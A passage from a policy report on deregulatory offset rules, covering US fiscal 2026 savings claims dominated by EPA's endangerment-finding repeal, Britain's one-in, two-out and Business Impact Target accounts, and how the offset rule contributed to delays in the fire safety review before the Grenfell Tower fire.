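### Fiscal 2026: one rule and $1.09 trillion

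The administration's July 2026 regulatory plan listed 702 deregulatory actions and projected $1.5 trillion in savings for the fiscal year (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*). Agencies had recorded $1.1 trillion in savings by 2 July, according to American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026). A single EPA rule accounted for $1.09 trillion of that.

Early in 2026 EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which was the legal basis for limiting emissions from new vehicles. It also rescinded the vehicle standards that rested on the finding. Without this rule, American Action Forum's figure for net savings in fiscal 2026 through 2 July falls to about $18 billion. If the nursing-home repeal, published in December 2025, is also excluded, the saving becomes a net cost of about $37 billion.

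Agencies were behind the ten-for-one target on the number of rules. The American Action Forum found 70 deregulatory rules and 11 regulatory ones, or between six and seven to one. Its later count for calendar 2026 was 70 to 13, or about five to one. OIRA can still report a ratio above ten to one because it also counts guidance and other actions that never appear as rules.

American Action Forum expected another $236 billion in savings if agencies finished every major rule they had scheduled by the end of September and the savings matched their proposed estimates. Weaker fuel-economy standards made up $219.5 billion of that. The full $236 billion would bring the year's total to $1.34 trillion, about $160 billion short of the projection. Agencies could close the gap with smaller rules, or OIRA could assign savings to informal actions, as it seems to have done the year before.

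By early December 2026, OIRA had released neither its accounts for fiscal 2026 nor the cost allowances it had promised for that year. The missing accounts may mean little, since the 2025 results came out only in late December. The missing allowances matter more, because the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center had expected them to be a better test of the order. Agencies would find it harder to stay within an allowance set in advance if they only deleted obsolete text. The fiscal year ended on 30 September, so if agencies did have allowances, the public never saw them while they applied.

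EPA said in October that its deregulatory actions had saved more than $1.6 trillion (WMAL, *EPA Says It Saved $1.6 Trillion in Deregulation*, 2026), which is more than the administration had projected for the whole government. Farber's *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (2026) calls EPA's claims of huge savings from repealing environmental rules "a house of cards". Even if EPA's cost estimate is right, its savings figure does not subtract the harm from additional emissions.

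### Which repeals removed health or safety protection?

The three largest repeals since January 2025 were the endangerment finding, the ownership rule and the nursing-home standards. The ownership rule was a measure against financial crime, and the other two concerned health. The vehicle standards repealed with the endangerment finding limited gases that EPA had found harmful to the public. The nursing-home rule would have required a registered nurse on site at all hours and a minimum amount of nursing time for each resident. Congress had already suspended enforcement until 2034, so the repeal removed a protection that residents did not yet have.

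CEI's inventory of economically significant rules, which has 25 deregulatory and 12 regulatory entries, includes several more cuts to protections. EPA repealed recent amendments to its limits on toxic air pollution from coal- and oil-fired power plants. The Department of Transportation relaxed requirements for pipelines in areas where the population has grown, and for transporting fuel. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rescinded a rule that would have extended its oversight to medical tests that laboratories design for their own use, but a court had already struck it down.

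The official list for fiscal 2025 also includes safety rules that agencies abandoned before they took effect. The Department of Agriculture withdrew a proposed framework for reducing salmonella in raw poultry. The Department of Transportation withdrew a proposal to require speed limiters on heavy trucks. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped proposals on cybersecurity at brokers and investment advisers and on conflicts of interest when these firms use predictive software. These are the clearest cases of safety rules that agencies dropped while an offset order was in force. Agencies received credit for withdrawals, which made abandoning these rules slightly more attractive, but the lists can't show whether any agency acted for that reason.

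A rescinded rule's title can also mislead about whether a protection was lost. The Department of Veterans Affairs took credit for rescinding directives on safe injection practices and on lead paint in its housing, but either directive may have been redundant or replaced by another document. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) ended a requirement to inspect homes in major disaster areas before insuring their mortgages. This more clearly removes a check, although lenders may still choose to inspect.

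Offsets are a poor explanation for the largest repeals. The rescission of the endangerment finding saved about 24 times the cost of all the regulatory actions that American Action Forum had recorded for the fiscal year by July. An agency looking only for offsets would not have needed to repeal anything so large. Katie Tracy of Public Citizen, a left-leaning nonprofit, argued in Government Executive's *Experts say Trump inflated his deregulation numbers* that the number of rules matters less than the transfer of harm and cost from companies to the public that the repeals represent.

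The repeal may still affect later safety rules, because EPA can bank the savings. A saving of $1.09 trillion is equivalent to about $76 billion a year indefinitely. If OIRA lets EPA keep the full credit, cost offsets will hardly limit the agency's new rules for years, and the White House will decide on other grounds which ones go ahead. The Department of Labor had no such reserve at the end of fiscal 2025, when its savings for the year rounded to zero.

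### How agencies met the target on paper

Regulatory experts of different political views told Government Executive in 2026 that the administration had overstated its deregulation. The lists contain at least nine ways of adding removals or savings, or of keeping costs out of the account:

- Cancelling requirements that had already lapsed. The chemical-security standards are the costliest example, and the tax guidance on collapsible corporations is the oddest.
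- Deleting rules that a court had already struck down. The Department of Agriculture removed inspection rules that its own entry describes as "vacated by court", and the Surface Transportation Board did the same with a rule on rail rate disputes.
- Dividing related work into many entries. The pipeline safety regulator has 16 separate entries for updating its references to particular industry standards. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 26 for procurement memos that it calls "Acquisition Policy Flashes". OIRA could have refused credit for such splitting, but all of these entries are on its final list.
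- Postponing a deadline. At least eight of EPA's 18 deregulatory actions were delays or extensions, including one for a rule on trichloroethylene, a solvent that causes cancer.
- Withdrawing a proposal, as the Department of Agriculture did with its salmonella framework. This removes no existing requirement.
- Counting routine decisions. Medicare's yearly payment update for psychiatric hospitals ranked fifth among the cost-cutting rules of 2025, with savings of $0.3 billion. The Department of Agriculture also took credit for allowing imports of fresh pineapple from Indonesia.
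- Assigning a value to an informal change without publishing the calculation, which American Action Forum suspects in the case of the shoes-off policy.
- Labelling a costly rule deregulatory, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with its altimeter requirements.
- Keeping costs out of the account. In calendar 2025 agencies exempted eight rules that cost $2.4 billion, almost as much as the $3.1 billion cost of the three rules they labelled regulatory. Commerce has the most exempt entries in the 2026 Agenda, 93, and American Action Forum finds the grounds for some of them "murky".

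Most of these methods fit the order's definitions, so agencies that used them broke no rule. Their effects differ considerably, though. Delaying a rule saves firms money while the delay lasts, and allowing a new fruit into the country gives importers a small gain. Cancelling a lapsed requirement changes nothing for a firm that had already stopped complying.

The administration maintains that deregulation can be real without changing the Code of Federal Regulations. OIRA describes guidance and agency policies as regulatory "dark matter" that imposes requirements on the American people. A spokesperson for the Office of Management and Budget told Government Executive that agencies had imposed costly policies through such documents, so they removed those policies the same way. OIRA also defends giving credit for small actions by pointing to similar conventions in Canada and Britain.

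The argument for counting guidance is strong when people have to follow it. Ten of HUD's 14 deregulatory actions were letters to mortgage lenders, and a lender that wants federal insurance on its loans cannot safely ignore them. The George Washington University center accepts that there is a legitimate case for counting guidance, but adds that every new administration cancels much of its predecessor's guidance. Outdated text can also burden companies, because a lawyer may have to read an old rule to establish that it no longer applies.

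That cost is probably small, though, so it would justify counting the deletion as a removal but not crediting it with large savings. The reply also doesn't fix the fault that critics found in 2017, which the 129-to-one ratio still has. OIRA's fiscal 2025 results don't include a like-for-like ratio such as the one it published for 2018, and their 43-to-one ratio for changes to the Code has the same fault.

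## What did Britain's offset targets remove, and what did they leave out?

Between 2011 and 2023, British governments set offset rules and cost-cutting targets. Outsiders can examine the British figures much more closely than the American ones because an independent committee checked the estimates, the government published a value for most measures, and the national auditor reviewed the system in 2016. The official figures show a net saving to business of £2.2 billion a year by the end of 2014, or about £10 billion over the 2010 to 2015 Parliament. Most of the gross savings came from a few decisions about pensions, energy and company accounts, and the government left many of its most expensive new rules out of the calculation.

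### From one-out to three-out

The coalition government announced one-in, one-out in September 2010 and applied it from January 2011. Officials measured each rule's direct cost to business as a yearly average. In January 2013 ministers moved to one-in, two-out, which doubled the savings required. The cap on the price of payday loans, for example, cost lenders an estimated £91 million a year, so it required savings of about £183 million.

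Ministers also froze new domestic regulation for firms with fewer than ten employees from April 2011 to March 2014. After that, departments were supposed to exempt small firms by default. But *Securing the evidence base for regulation* (2015), a review by the Regulatory Policy Committee, which checked the government's estimates, found a full exemption in only 3 of the 83 proposals it examined. Departments usually decided against one because they thought it would defeat the purpose of the rule.

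An Act of 2015 then required every new government to set a Business Impact Target for the cost of its regulatory decisions over the Parliament. In March 2016 the Conservative government set a target of a £10 billion reduction between 2015 and 2020. Three-out began that year and ended in 2017, according to *Regulating for growth* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending auditor. An early election cut that Parliament short. The next government aimed for a £9 billion reduction, and the one elected in 2019 aimed only to stop the total from rising. Ministers abandoned the target in 2023.

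The new target also changed a measure's score to its cost or saving over its first five years, so a rule that cost firms £1 million a year counted as £5 million.

### The committee that checked the estimates

The Regulatory Policy Committee began work in late 2009, and ministers gave it a stronger role in August 2010. A department that wanted a new rule had to send the committee its impact assessment, which sets out a rule's expected costs and benefits. Ministers said no proposal should get Cabinet approval until the committee had rated the assessment fit for purpose. The committee also validated the figure for the cost to business, and the government could enter only validated figures in its accounts.

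The largest correction concerned workplace pensions. The Department for Work and Pensions first estimated that changing the inflation index for pension increases would save employers more than £7 billion a year. The estimate fell to £3.3 billion after the Regulatory Policy Committee questioned its assumptions, including how far the old and new indices would diverge. The committee also corrected 33 other assessments by a combined £585 million a year. In 28 of them, the department had understated a cost or overstated a saving. These errors were not necessarily deliberate, but the pattern is a good reason to have someone outside the department check the figures. The US accounts have no equivalent check, because OIRA both runs the scheme and decides what counts.

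Departments went ahead with consultations in 14 cases, including the payday loan cap, even though the committee had rated the assessments unfit. The committee could not fail an assessment for neglecting a rule's wider effects on society, so a department that estimated the cost to firms correctly could pass with a poor analysis of injuries prevented or caused.

### The ten decisions behind the £10 billion

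Ten decisions produced more than 90 percent of the savings claimed for 2010 to 2015, according to the National Audit Office's *The Business Impact Target* (2016), the main evaluation of the British system. The auditors named three: the pension index, audits of small companies and guidance on contaminated land. The government's *Complete list of validated costs and benefits of regulatory and deregulatory proposals* (2015) gives a value for almost every measure, and these are its ten largest savings:

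| Decision | Saving to business (£ million a year) |
|---|---|
| Lower inflation index for increases in workplace pensions | 3,342 |
| Smaller energy-efficiency obligation on energy suppliers | 604 |
| Fewer audit and accounting duties for small companies and subsidiaries | 304 |
| Simpler guidance on contaminated land | 132 |
| Later start of automatic pension enrolment for small employers | 131 |
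| Review of housing standards | 96 |
| Changes to consultation on collective redundancies | 66 |
| Underground access for oil and gas companies | 65 |
| Changes to standard petroleum licence terms | 46 |
| Changes to stake and prize limits on gaming machines | 34 |

A change to the pension index accounts for more than 60 percent of the £5.4 billion in gross savings. It let pension schemes raise payments in line with the Consumer Prices Index instead of the Retail Prices Index, which usually rises faster. Employers saved money because pensioners received smaller increases. Most of the saving was therefore a transfer from pensioners to employers, but the offset account recorded only the employers' gain.

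The largest new cost, £2.7 billion a year, also concerned pensions. It came from requiring employers to enrol their workers in a pension scheme automatically. Without the two pension entries, the account still shows a net saving of about £1.6 billion a year, but £604 million of that came from shrinking an energy scheme that the same government had introduced.

None of the ten was mainly a safety rule, though the guidance on contaminated land comes closest because it concerns pollution that can harm people. The safety rules further down the list have much smaller values. The largest are a change to the fire-safety rules in the Building Regulations on light diffusers and wall coverings (£22.3 million a year), new rules for managing construction sites (£19.6 million), crew certificates for work boats (£14.9 million), a higher speed limit for heavy lorries on single carriageways (£11.8 million)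 and rules on electrical work in homes (£11.8 million). Together they make up about 1.5 percent of the gross savings.

The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, made nine other validated cuts, including changes to the rules on mines, explosives and docks. Together they saved £1.2 million a year. Its revision of the general safety duties of self-employed people counted as zero.

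Because the accounts left out benefits, a small saving does not mean that a change had a small effect on safety. The fire-safety entry is the most obvious concern, because officials had not finished reviewing that part of the regulations when the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The accounts do show that safety rules offered little chance of large savings, and that departments still made some cuts to them.

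Departments also issued new protective rules while two-out was in force, including requirements for smoke alarms, which cost £2.9 million a year, and carbon monoxide alarms, which cost £0.8 million. Together these needed about £7.5 million in offsetting savings. The housing department responsible for them could find the offsets easily because it had just recorded £96 million in savings from its review of housing standards. Ministers also introduced the cap on payday loans, even though it was far more expensive.

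Of the 516 decisions that counted under the scheme, 119 added costs to business and 214 reduced regulation. The other 183 counted as zero because the new rule saved firms money, had no net effect on them, or had an effect nobody could quantify. The rule did not bind every department equally. In July 2016 Graham Turnock, who ran the unit in charge of the scheme, told MPs that the Home Office had "ended up in deficit" under two-out. The transcript, the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), records no penalty for this.

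### What the accounts left out

The committee scrutinised 951 regulatory decisions that became law between 2010 and 2015, and 435 of them, or 46 percent, did not count towards the savings. The largest group was the 297 decisions that implemented European Union law. The government also excluded international agreements, regulators' fees and charges, emergency measures and rules to protect the financial system as a whole.

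The excluded costs came to £2.8 billion a year, more than the official net saving of £2.2 billion. Two EU laws on investment funds and failing banks cost £1.6 billion a year, and the other EU rules validated from 2013 cost £730 million. The committee estimated another £467 million for the other excluded measures whose costs it could estimate. The total leaves out the rules that separated banks' everyday business from their riskier activities, which the Treasury expected to cost at least £1.8 billion a year. Many of these rules had good reasons behind them, but a firm that had to comply with all of them would not have seen its regulatory costs fall.

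The exclusion of European rules mattered most for safety. The excluded rules covered toy safety (£45.4 million a year), asbestos (£22 million), industrial pollution (£130 million) and sulphur in ships' fuel (£400 million). Britain had to adopt them, so an offset rule could not have stopped them. New safety rules needed an offset if a British minister chose to make them, but not if they came from Brussels.

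The scheme discouraged ministers from going further than an EU law required, because the extra cost usually counted against the target. The Regulatory Policy Committee found only six new cases of ministers doing so in the Parliament. The three with continuing costs, which included rules on explosive ingredients and on major industrial accidents, cost £1.4 million a year between them. Departments also cut back older rules that went beyond the EU minimum, including those on construction sites. The offset may have led departments to avoid extra protection, but ministers had also been criticising such additions for their own sake, so the count does not show how much was due to the offset.

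After 2015 the gap between the accounts and firms' actual costs widened. By June 2016 the government had recorded £0.9 billion of savings towards its £10 billion target, while decisions that did not count towards the target had added £8.3 billion in costs. The National Living Wage, a higher legal minimum wage for older workers, accounted for £4.1 billion of the £8.3 billion, and other minimum wage increases for £3.1 billion. Neither is a safety rule, but ministers' exclusion of the National Living Wage shows how easily a government can exempt a policy it wants.

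Ministers argued that cuts in corporation tax and National Insurance would more than compensate employers. At the hearing, Joe Perkins of the National Audit Office replied that the same budget had introduced a levy to pay for apprenticeships, and that its changes to business taxes were expected to add about £3 billion a year overall by 2020-21. Michael Gibbons, who chaired the Regulatory Policy Committee, said that the wage would have counted under the previous Parliament's rules and that his committee wanted it included. The audit office concluded that excluding it left the government open to claims of "cherry-picking".

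### Carrier bags and an expired energy scheme

Almost all of the savings in the first year of the Business Impact Target came from a new regulation that required shops to charge customers 5p for a plastic bag. The Regulatory Policy Committee valued the benefit to shops at £203 million a year, or about £1 billion over five years, because they collected the money and bought fewer bags. The government invited shops to give the proceeds to charity but did not require it, so the committee did not subtract the donations. It also left out any fall in customers' spending on other things, which it treated as an indirect effect.

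Before 2015, a new regulation that benefited business counted as zero. After the rules changed, such a regulation could help offset others, as the US aviation regulator's altimeter rule could once it was labelled deregulatory. One MP pointed out that a higher bag charge would have brought the government closer to its target. Gibbons agreed that the charge was "not deregulation as we know it", but defended counting it as a correct use of the rules. The charge was also weak evidence of new effort, since the previous Parliament had already legislated for it.

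An accident of timing produced the largest saving of the 2015 to 2017 period. The Energy Company Obligation required large energy suppliers to pay for insulation and other home efficiency measures. When one version of the scheme expired in March 2017, the government recorded a saving of £3.9 billion. A temporary replacement cost £864 million, and ministers had already announced a further scheme that would cost about £2 billion. The cost of that further scheme was left out because it would not begin until October 2018, and the law allowed the government to count a measure only once it was in force.

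BEIS's *Business Impact Target* (2018) therefore reported a final total of £6.6 billion. If the planned energy scheme had counted, the total would have been about £4.6 billion. The timing improved the result, but either total exceeds the £4 billion that the business ministry considered a proportionate share of the target for a two-year Parliament.

Other savings also came from measures very unlike ordinary repeals. Officials claimed £454 million for guidance explaining that some 260,000 landlords and universities did not have to fit heat meters under 2014 regulations. The guidance spared them that cost, but it mostly corrected rules that officials had drawn too widely. Officials also counted a saving of just over £1 billion from moving two planned increases in pension contributions to the start of the tax year.

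### Why the real effects remain unknown

The £10 billion for 2010 to 2015 is a sum of forecasts. Departments estimated what each change would cost or save before it took effect, and the committee checked the estimates. To learn what happened, officials would have had to ask firms a few years later what they had spent, and check whether accidents, pollution or fraud had changed. Government guidance told departments to do this within five years.

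Departments seldom reviewed their decisions afterward. They made 83 decisions in 2011 that counted under the scheme, but by June 2016 they had completed only two independently assessed reviews and scheduled five more. The National Audit Office also examined ten impact assessments from the new Parliament and found that none included a plan for a later review. Even where departments did monitor a rule, the central unit did not update its published savings, because it feared that departments would report new evidence only when it helped them meet their targets.

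Without these reviews, the savings figures may be wrong, because firms may have kept doing what a repealed rule had required, or may never have complied with it. Any harm is also unmeasured, including any from the change to the fire rules on wall coverings.

Departments often neglected such effects at the start as well. In 2014 the committee found a rigorous analysis of wider costs and benefits in only a third of the assessments it examined. Seven of the 14 departments told the auditors that deregulation conflicted with their overall policy aims. This is the most direct evidence in the audit that the targets may have pushed departments away from what they thought best. But the survey answer concerns conflict in general, and the summary findings include no example of a department giving up a safety rule as a result.

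Rules that nobody made are even harder to find. Of the more than 1,200 proposals that went to the committee, 272 never reached a final impact assessment. Some may have been protections that departments dropped for lack of offsets, but others may have been bad ideas, or deregulatory proposals that met opposition during consultation, and it is impossible to tell which from the number alone. A department that expected trouble finding offsets might also have abandoned an idea before writing any assessment.

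Ministers believed that the policy had this deterrent effect and were proud of it. The foreword to the Better Regulation Executive's *The Ninth Statement of New Regulation* (2014) said that "regulation is now viewed as a last resort, rather than the default". The committee's evidence supports this only modestly. About half of the 2014 assessments for new regulation that it sampled explained why an alternative to regulation would not work, but only 12 percent estimated an alternative's costs and benefits. Officials who regarded regulation as a last resort would presumably have compared the alternatives more often.

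The auditors credited the Better Regulation Executive, the central unit, with getting officials across government to pay more attention to regulatory costs. They also said that the committee's checks were thorough and had made assessments more transparent. Business groups broadly agreed. Tom Thackray of the Confederation of British Industry, a large employers' group, told MPs that the main benefit was inside government, but that the target gave departments an incentive to game the system. Only 3 percent of the members surveyed by the Federation of Small Businesses had noticed any effect.

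One department told the auditors that managing the accounting took up 80 percent of the resources it devoted to its deregulation targets, as Brecknell reported in *Departments urged to consider social impact of drive to cut red tape*. The officials doing this work could otherwise have been looking for outdated rules or reviewing the effects of earlier changes.

### Why the government dropped the target

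By 2026 the National Audit Office had counted at least ten government-wide initiatives since 2005 to reduce the cost of regulation. Neither the business department nor the Treasury had formally evaluated why some of the earlier ones did better than others. The auditors nonetheless described the 2005 and 2010 programmes as successful in cutting costs, and gave the ten large decisions as an example of useful prioritisation. That is generous, because the largest of those decisions reduced employers' pension costs at pensioners' expense, which is weak evidence of how well departments identified wasteful rules.

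The government missed the last version of its target by a wide margin, even on the lower of two estimates. It had promised to keep the cost of regulation level after the 2019 election, but the auditors report that new rules had added £17 billion a year to net direct business costs by August 2023. The yearly figure is probably much lower. In the same report, the auditors add up about 100 impact assessments from 2020 to 2024 and find an increase of close to £3 billion a year. The target counted five years of costs for each measure, which would explain most of the difference.

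The UK government plausibly abandoned the target because it had missed it, but the audit does not give an official reason. The government came closest to giving one in 2021, when it agreed in a reply to a parliamentary committee that the target needed reform to "accurately capture the impacts of regulation". It was then consulting on changes to the whole system. The political mood had also shifted. In its *Regulatory Overview* of the 2015 to 2017 Parliament, the Regulatory Policy Committee wrote that Brexit, the Grenfell fire and other events had increased public debate about how regulation affects people other than businesses.

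Brexit also removed the basis for the largest exclusion, which was for EU rules. In 2016 Sir Martin Donnelly, the senior official at the business department, told MPs that rules Britain had previously taken from the EU would normally count towards the target once Britain made them itself. The target had covered about half of the government's decisions and would have applied to many more, including safety rules that had never needed an offset. The current government has chosen a narrower target of cutting administrative burden by 25 percent.

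## Did Britain's offset rule delay the fire safety review before the Grenfell Tower fire?

Britain's offset rule helped delay the fire safety review, most clearly in 2015, when officials merged it into a much larger review so that savings elsewhere could cover its costs. But the review was already late by then, for reasons that had little to do with offsets, and an earlier review might not have dealt with the cladding that burned at Grenfell Tower. The evidence is unusually detailed for a safety rule that a government failed to make, because a public inquiry read the department's emails and questioned its officials and ministers. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, follows the review almost month by month.

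### A promise to a coroner

A fire at Lakanal House, a block of flats in south London, killed six people in 2009. After the inquests in 2013, the coroner, Frances Kirkham, wrote to the housing department, then called the Department for Communities and Local Government, about Approved Document B. This is the government's guidance on fire safety in buildings. The Building Regulations set only broad requirements, such as limiting the spread of fire over external walls, and builders use the guidance to learn which designs and materials meet them.

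Kirkham had found the guidance "a most difficult document to use", according to Inside Housing's *Deregulation rules left officials ‘between a rock and a hard place’*. She asked the department to make sure it was clear on the spread of fire over the outside of a building and that the wide range of people who work on buildings could understand it. She also wanted it to help people who maintain or refurbish older housing.

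Officials could have rewritten the pages on external walls by themselves. They advised ministers to review the whole document instead, and never offered them the shorter job as an option. On 20 May 2013 Eric Pickles, the communities secretary, told the coroner that he expected a new edition in 2016 or 2017. The plans then changed repeatedly:

| Date of the plan | What officials expected |
|---|---|
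| May 2013 | New edition of Approved Document B in 2016 or 2017 |
| March 2015 | Research finished by early 2017, review continuing throughout 2018 |
| September 2015 | Simpler guidance by October 2017, technical review finished by October 2019 |
| November 2015 | New regulations and guidance in force in 2018 |
| April 2016 | Guidance revised by mid-2018 and regulations by 2019 |
| September 2016 | Supporting research project finished by 31 May 2019 |

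On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, spread up the outside of the building through combustible cladding, and 72 people died. The refurbishment that added the cladding had finished in mid-2016. At the time of the fire, officials had still not published the discussion paper meant to open the review.

### Why clearer wording counted as a cost

The offset rule covered guidance as well as regulations. Under one-in, one-out, the government counted guidance as regulation if ignoring it could bring someone into conflict with the law. Under one-in, two-out, the UK government's *Better Regulation Framework Manual* (2013) covered guidance "issued under statutory powers" and set no minimum size. It also listed familiarisation cost, the estimated cost to firms of reading and learning a new text, as an example of an impact to count.

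Officials therefore believed that even a clearer version of Approved Document B would need an offset. Richard Harral, who became the department's head of technical policy in January 2014, told the Inquiry that he had assumed this. Brian Martin, the official in day-to-day charge of the document, and Bob Ledsome, the deputy director above them both, said that any change that required the industry to learn new wording would count as a cost. Inside Housing reported that the official instructions contradicted each other on whether the rules covered such non-mandatory guidance, but Harral said it was always "very clear" that they did.

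The sums were probably small. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50,000 people in the construction industry each spent four hours on a new edition, at a cost of £40 an hour. The one-off cost to the industry would be £8 million. Officials would have spread it over ten years at the government's standard discount rate of 3.5 percent, which gives about £0.9 million a year. Two-out would have required savings of about £1.9 million a year, and three-out about £2.8 million.

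Substantive changes would have cost far more. Harral expected the fire review to impose "quite significant cost" on the industry, to address problems such as timber-frame buildings and smoke extraction from basements. Stricter cladding rules would also have been expensive. In a consultation on its later ban on combustible materials in external walls, the UK government estimated that the measures it was assessing would directly cost business £33.8 million a year. Under three-out, a department would have needed more than £100 million a year in savings to offset that.

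James Wharton, the junior minister responsible for the Building Regulations from May 2015, however, told the Inquiry that clarifying the document would reduce regulation. His view is partly consistent with the manual, which had departments count net cost. A simpler document could count as a saving if it saved firms more time than they spent learning it, and a change counted as zero if nobody could value its net effect.

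Martin had already handled a change to fire guidance under the offset rule. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Changes to Part B (Fire safety) of the Building Regulations in England* (2012), which names him as the contact, classed a change to Approved Document B as an "out". The UK government's final assessment valued it at £24.4 million a year, and the official list of savings gives £22.3 million. The entry refers to "wall coverings", meaning wallpaper and similar linings inside buildings, not external cladding. The government told Parliament that independent research had found no adverse effect on safety. Because the change relaxed the guidance, it counted in the department's favour under the offset rule, whereas a clarification that stopped builders from using a cheap cladding panel would have counted against it.

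Officials could also argue for delay on grounds of cost. In May 2013 they warned Pickles that a full review of the document would have a "disruptive effect on the construction industry". Their advice to a junior minister a month earlier had contained no such warning, and Martin could not explain why they had added it. He accepted that they might have done so to get a warm reception in a department committed to deregulation.

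### Why officials merged the reviews

In the summer of 2015 Ledsome and Harral proposed making the fire review part of a wider review of the Building Regulations. They thought changes to the fire guidance alone might impose significant costs on the industry. In a larger package, cuts to other requirements could balance those costs, and ministers would be more likely to agree. Housing Today reported Harral's fear that the fire changes would otherwise be "stranded". He told the Inquiry: "Whatever that cost, we would need at least twice that amount of deregulation".

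Offsets were one reason for the decision, but officials also thought that one programme would be more coherent than piecemeal changes. Melanie Dawes, the department's permanent secretary, did not know of the decision at the time but later defended it on similar grounds.

Harral sent the proposal to ministers on 15 September 2015. He stressed the savings a four-year review could bring to industry, but didn't point out that the timetable broke the promise to the coroner or that some of the work affected people's lives. Wharton discussed the proposal with senior officials in October and accepted their advice.

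After the merger, officials could not start until ministers approved a discussion paper on the whole package, so the fire guidance had to wait for everything else. Ledsome conceded that merging the work risked creating "a bit of a slowest ship in the convoy". New ministers arrived in July 2016, after the Brexit referendum, and the department's planning director told Harral's team not to rush them. That autumn the office of Gavin Barwell, the new junior minister, said he would look at only the most urgent papers until the department had published its housing White Paper, which slipped from the autumn to February 2017. Barwell approved the discussion paper in April 2017, just as the prime minister called a general election, but Ledsome and Harral said they never heard that he had.

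The merger is the best evidence that the offset rule caused delay, because the two officials who proposed it both gave the need for savings as a reason, and the merged review then stalled on matters unrelated to fire. But the merger may not have been necessary. Harral said he didn't want to have to find all the savings within the fire section, though the manual required only that each department find savings, not that they come from the same set of regulations.

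The department also had savings to spare. By March 2015, its validated entries in the *Complete list of validated costs and benefits of regulatory and deregulatory proposals* added up to about £208 million a year of savings against about £6 million of new costs. Until the election that May, this surplus could have covered the cost of a clearer passage on external walls many times over. Each Parliament had its own target, so the surplus may not have helped in the summer of 2015, when Harral had more reason to worry than he would have had a year earlier.

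The same division had found offsets when the government tightened the energy-efficiency part of the Building Regulations in 2013. Officials looked for requirements they could simplify to cover the cost, and the official list records the change as having zero net cost to business. The offset rule did not prevent costly changes to building standards when ministers wanted them and officials looked for savings.

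### No one asked for an exemption

The manual gave safety rules no general exemption from two-out, but the Cabinet sub-committee that enforced the rule could exempt individual measures "in exceptional circumstances". A department could argue for a waiver in the letter that asked for clearance. The government had accepted safety as grounds for waiving another rule. New regulations normally had to start on one of two fixed dates a year, but officials could ask for a different date in an emergency involving public safety.

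Ledsome told the Grenfell Tower Inquiry that his division had never considered asking for an exemption for the Building Regulations, and that he thought the policy would have made any case for one difficult. Harral said it was "way beyond my pay grade" to suggest setting the rules aside. The Inquiry concluded that nobody can know whether ministers would have granted an exemption. It also found that people across government did not fully understand the limits of the policy or how to seek an exemption, which it called a serious flaw because so many regulations affect public safety.

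Ministers kept the National Living Wage out of the next Parliament's accounts, which shows they could set the offset rule aside for a policy they cared about. But they could hardly have properly judged a request on fire guidance, because their officials had not told them it was urgent.

### Officials against ministers

Officials and ministers gave the Inquiry very different accounts of how deregulation had affected the department. Anthony Burd, Harral's predecessor, said he and his team spent an inordinate amount of time looking for things to deregulate. Harral described a general view in government that regulation was bad. Martin said that after the 2015 election even an answer to a frequently asked question needed political approval, and that putting more resources into fire protection seemed to go against government policy. In July 2015, when colleagues asked for the unit cost of individual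 regulations, Martin wrote, "It's better than actually doing something I suppose".

The former ministers remembered little of this pressure. Stephen Williams, the junior minister from October 2013 to May 2015, thought officials would have found a way to resist any pressure to weaken safety standards. Wharton was not aware that any officials felt constrained. Pickles told the Inquiry that it would have been "ludicrous" to apply the deregulation policy to the Building Regulations, and blamed officials for making "political assumptions".

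Both groups had reasons to shift the blame, so the Grenfell Tower Inquiry relied on documents from the time, which supported the officials. Pickles had written to colleagues seeking clearance from the deregulation committees for changes to the Building Regulations, which he would not have needed if the regulations were exempt. In May 2013, the month he replied to the coroner, he also wrote to the Welsh Government criticising it for adding to the burden of regulation by requiring sprinklers in new homes. Pickles argued that the exemption of the Fire Safety Order, a 2005 law, showed that the Building Regulations were exempt too, but the Inquiry found that he had confused two separate sets of rules.

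The Inquiry accepted Dawes's evidence that deregulation had "cast quite a shadow" over the department, and found that the policy had inhibited officials from giving ministers candid advice about the risks of not regulating. The department conceded much of this before the Inquiry reported. Its lawyer said that officials had "felt unable" to escalate fire safety warnings, according to Building's *Government admits deregulation left officials “unable” to escalate fire safety warnings*. Ministers accepted all of the Inquiry's findings in the UK government's formal response, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025).

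These findings concern the whole deregulation policy, not just the offset rule. The policy also included the Red Tape Challenge, a campaign that asked the public which rules to scrap or improve, and strong signals from ministers about what they wanted to hear. Harral recalled that the planning minister Nick Boles was at first "quite enthusiastic" about higher space standards for homes, then decided against them because they were regulation. That objection did not depend on an offset calculation. Without the offset rule, the same ministers might have discouraged officials almost as much, though officials would have had no reason to merge reviews in search of savings.

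### Other causes of the delay

The department had neglected the fire risks of external walls long before the one-in, one-out offset rule began in 2011, so offsets cannot explain those earlier failures. In 1999 a parliamentary committee recommended that a large-scale test of whole cladding systems replace the existing requirements in the guidance, but the department did not act. In 2001 it commissioned a test in which aluminium panels with a polyethylene core, the type later used at Grenfell, burned violently, and it did not publish the results. Officials revised Approved Document B in 2005 and 2006 but left the guidance on external walls unclear.

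Martin's conduct also mattered a great deal. His 2013 advice gave ministers the impression that the coroner's concerns were groundless, and he admitted to the Inquiry that he and others had thought the 2006 edition of the guidance already met some of them. The Inquiry attributed this partly to misplaced pride of authorship. MPs in the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Fire Safety wrote to the department at least 14 times between March 2014 and April 2017, often to ask for a quicker review. In November 2014 Martin told a colleague that "we'll do it when we're ready". He later said that the group's proposals were inconsistent with government policy. That may be true, but his emails don't suggest that he was eager to revise the guidance and held back only by the offset rule.

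He also had few people to help him. In 2006 the division had 14 construction professionals and three senior civil servants. By 2015 it had five technical specialists and one senior civil servant, and was banned from hiring consultants. The remaining staff spent much of their time on the Housing Standards Review, which was due to finish in October 2014 but ran until March 2015.

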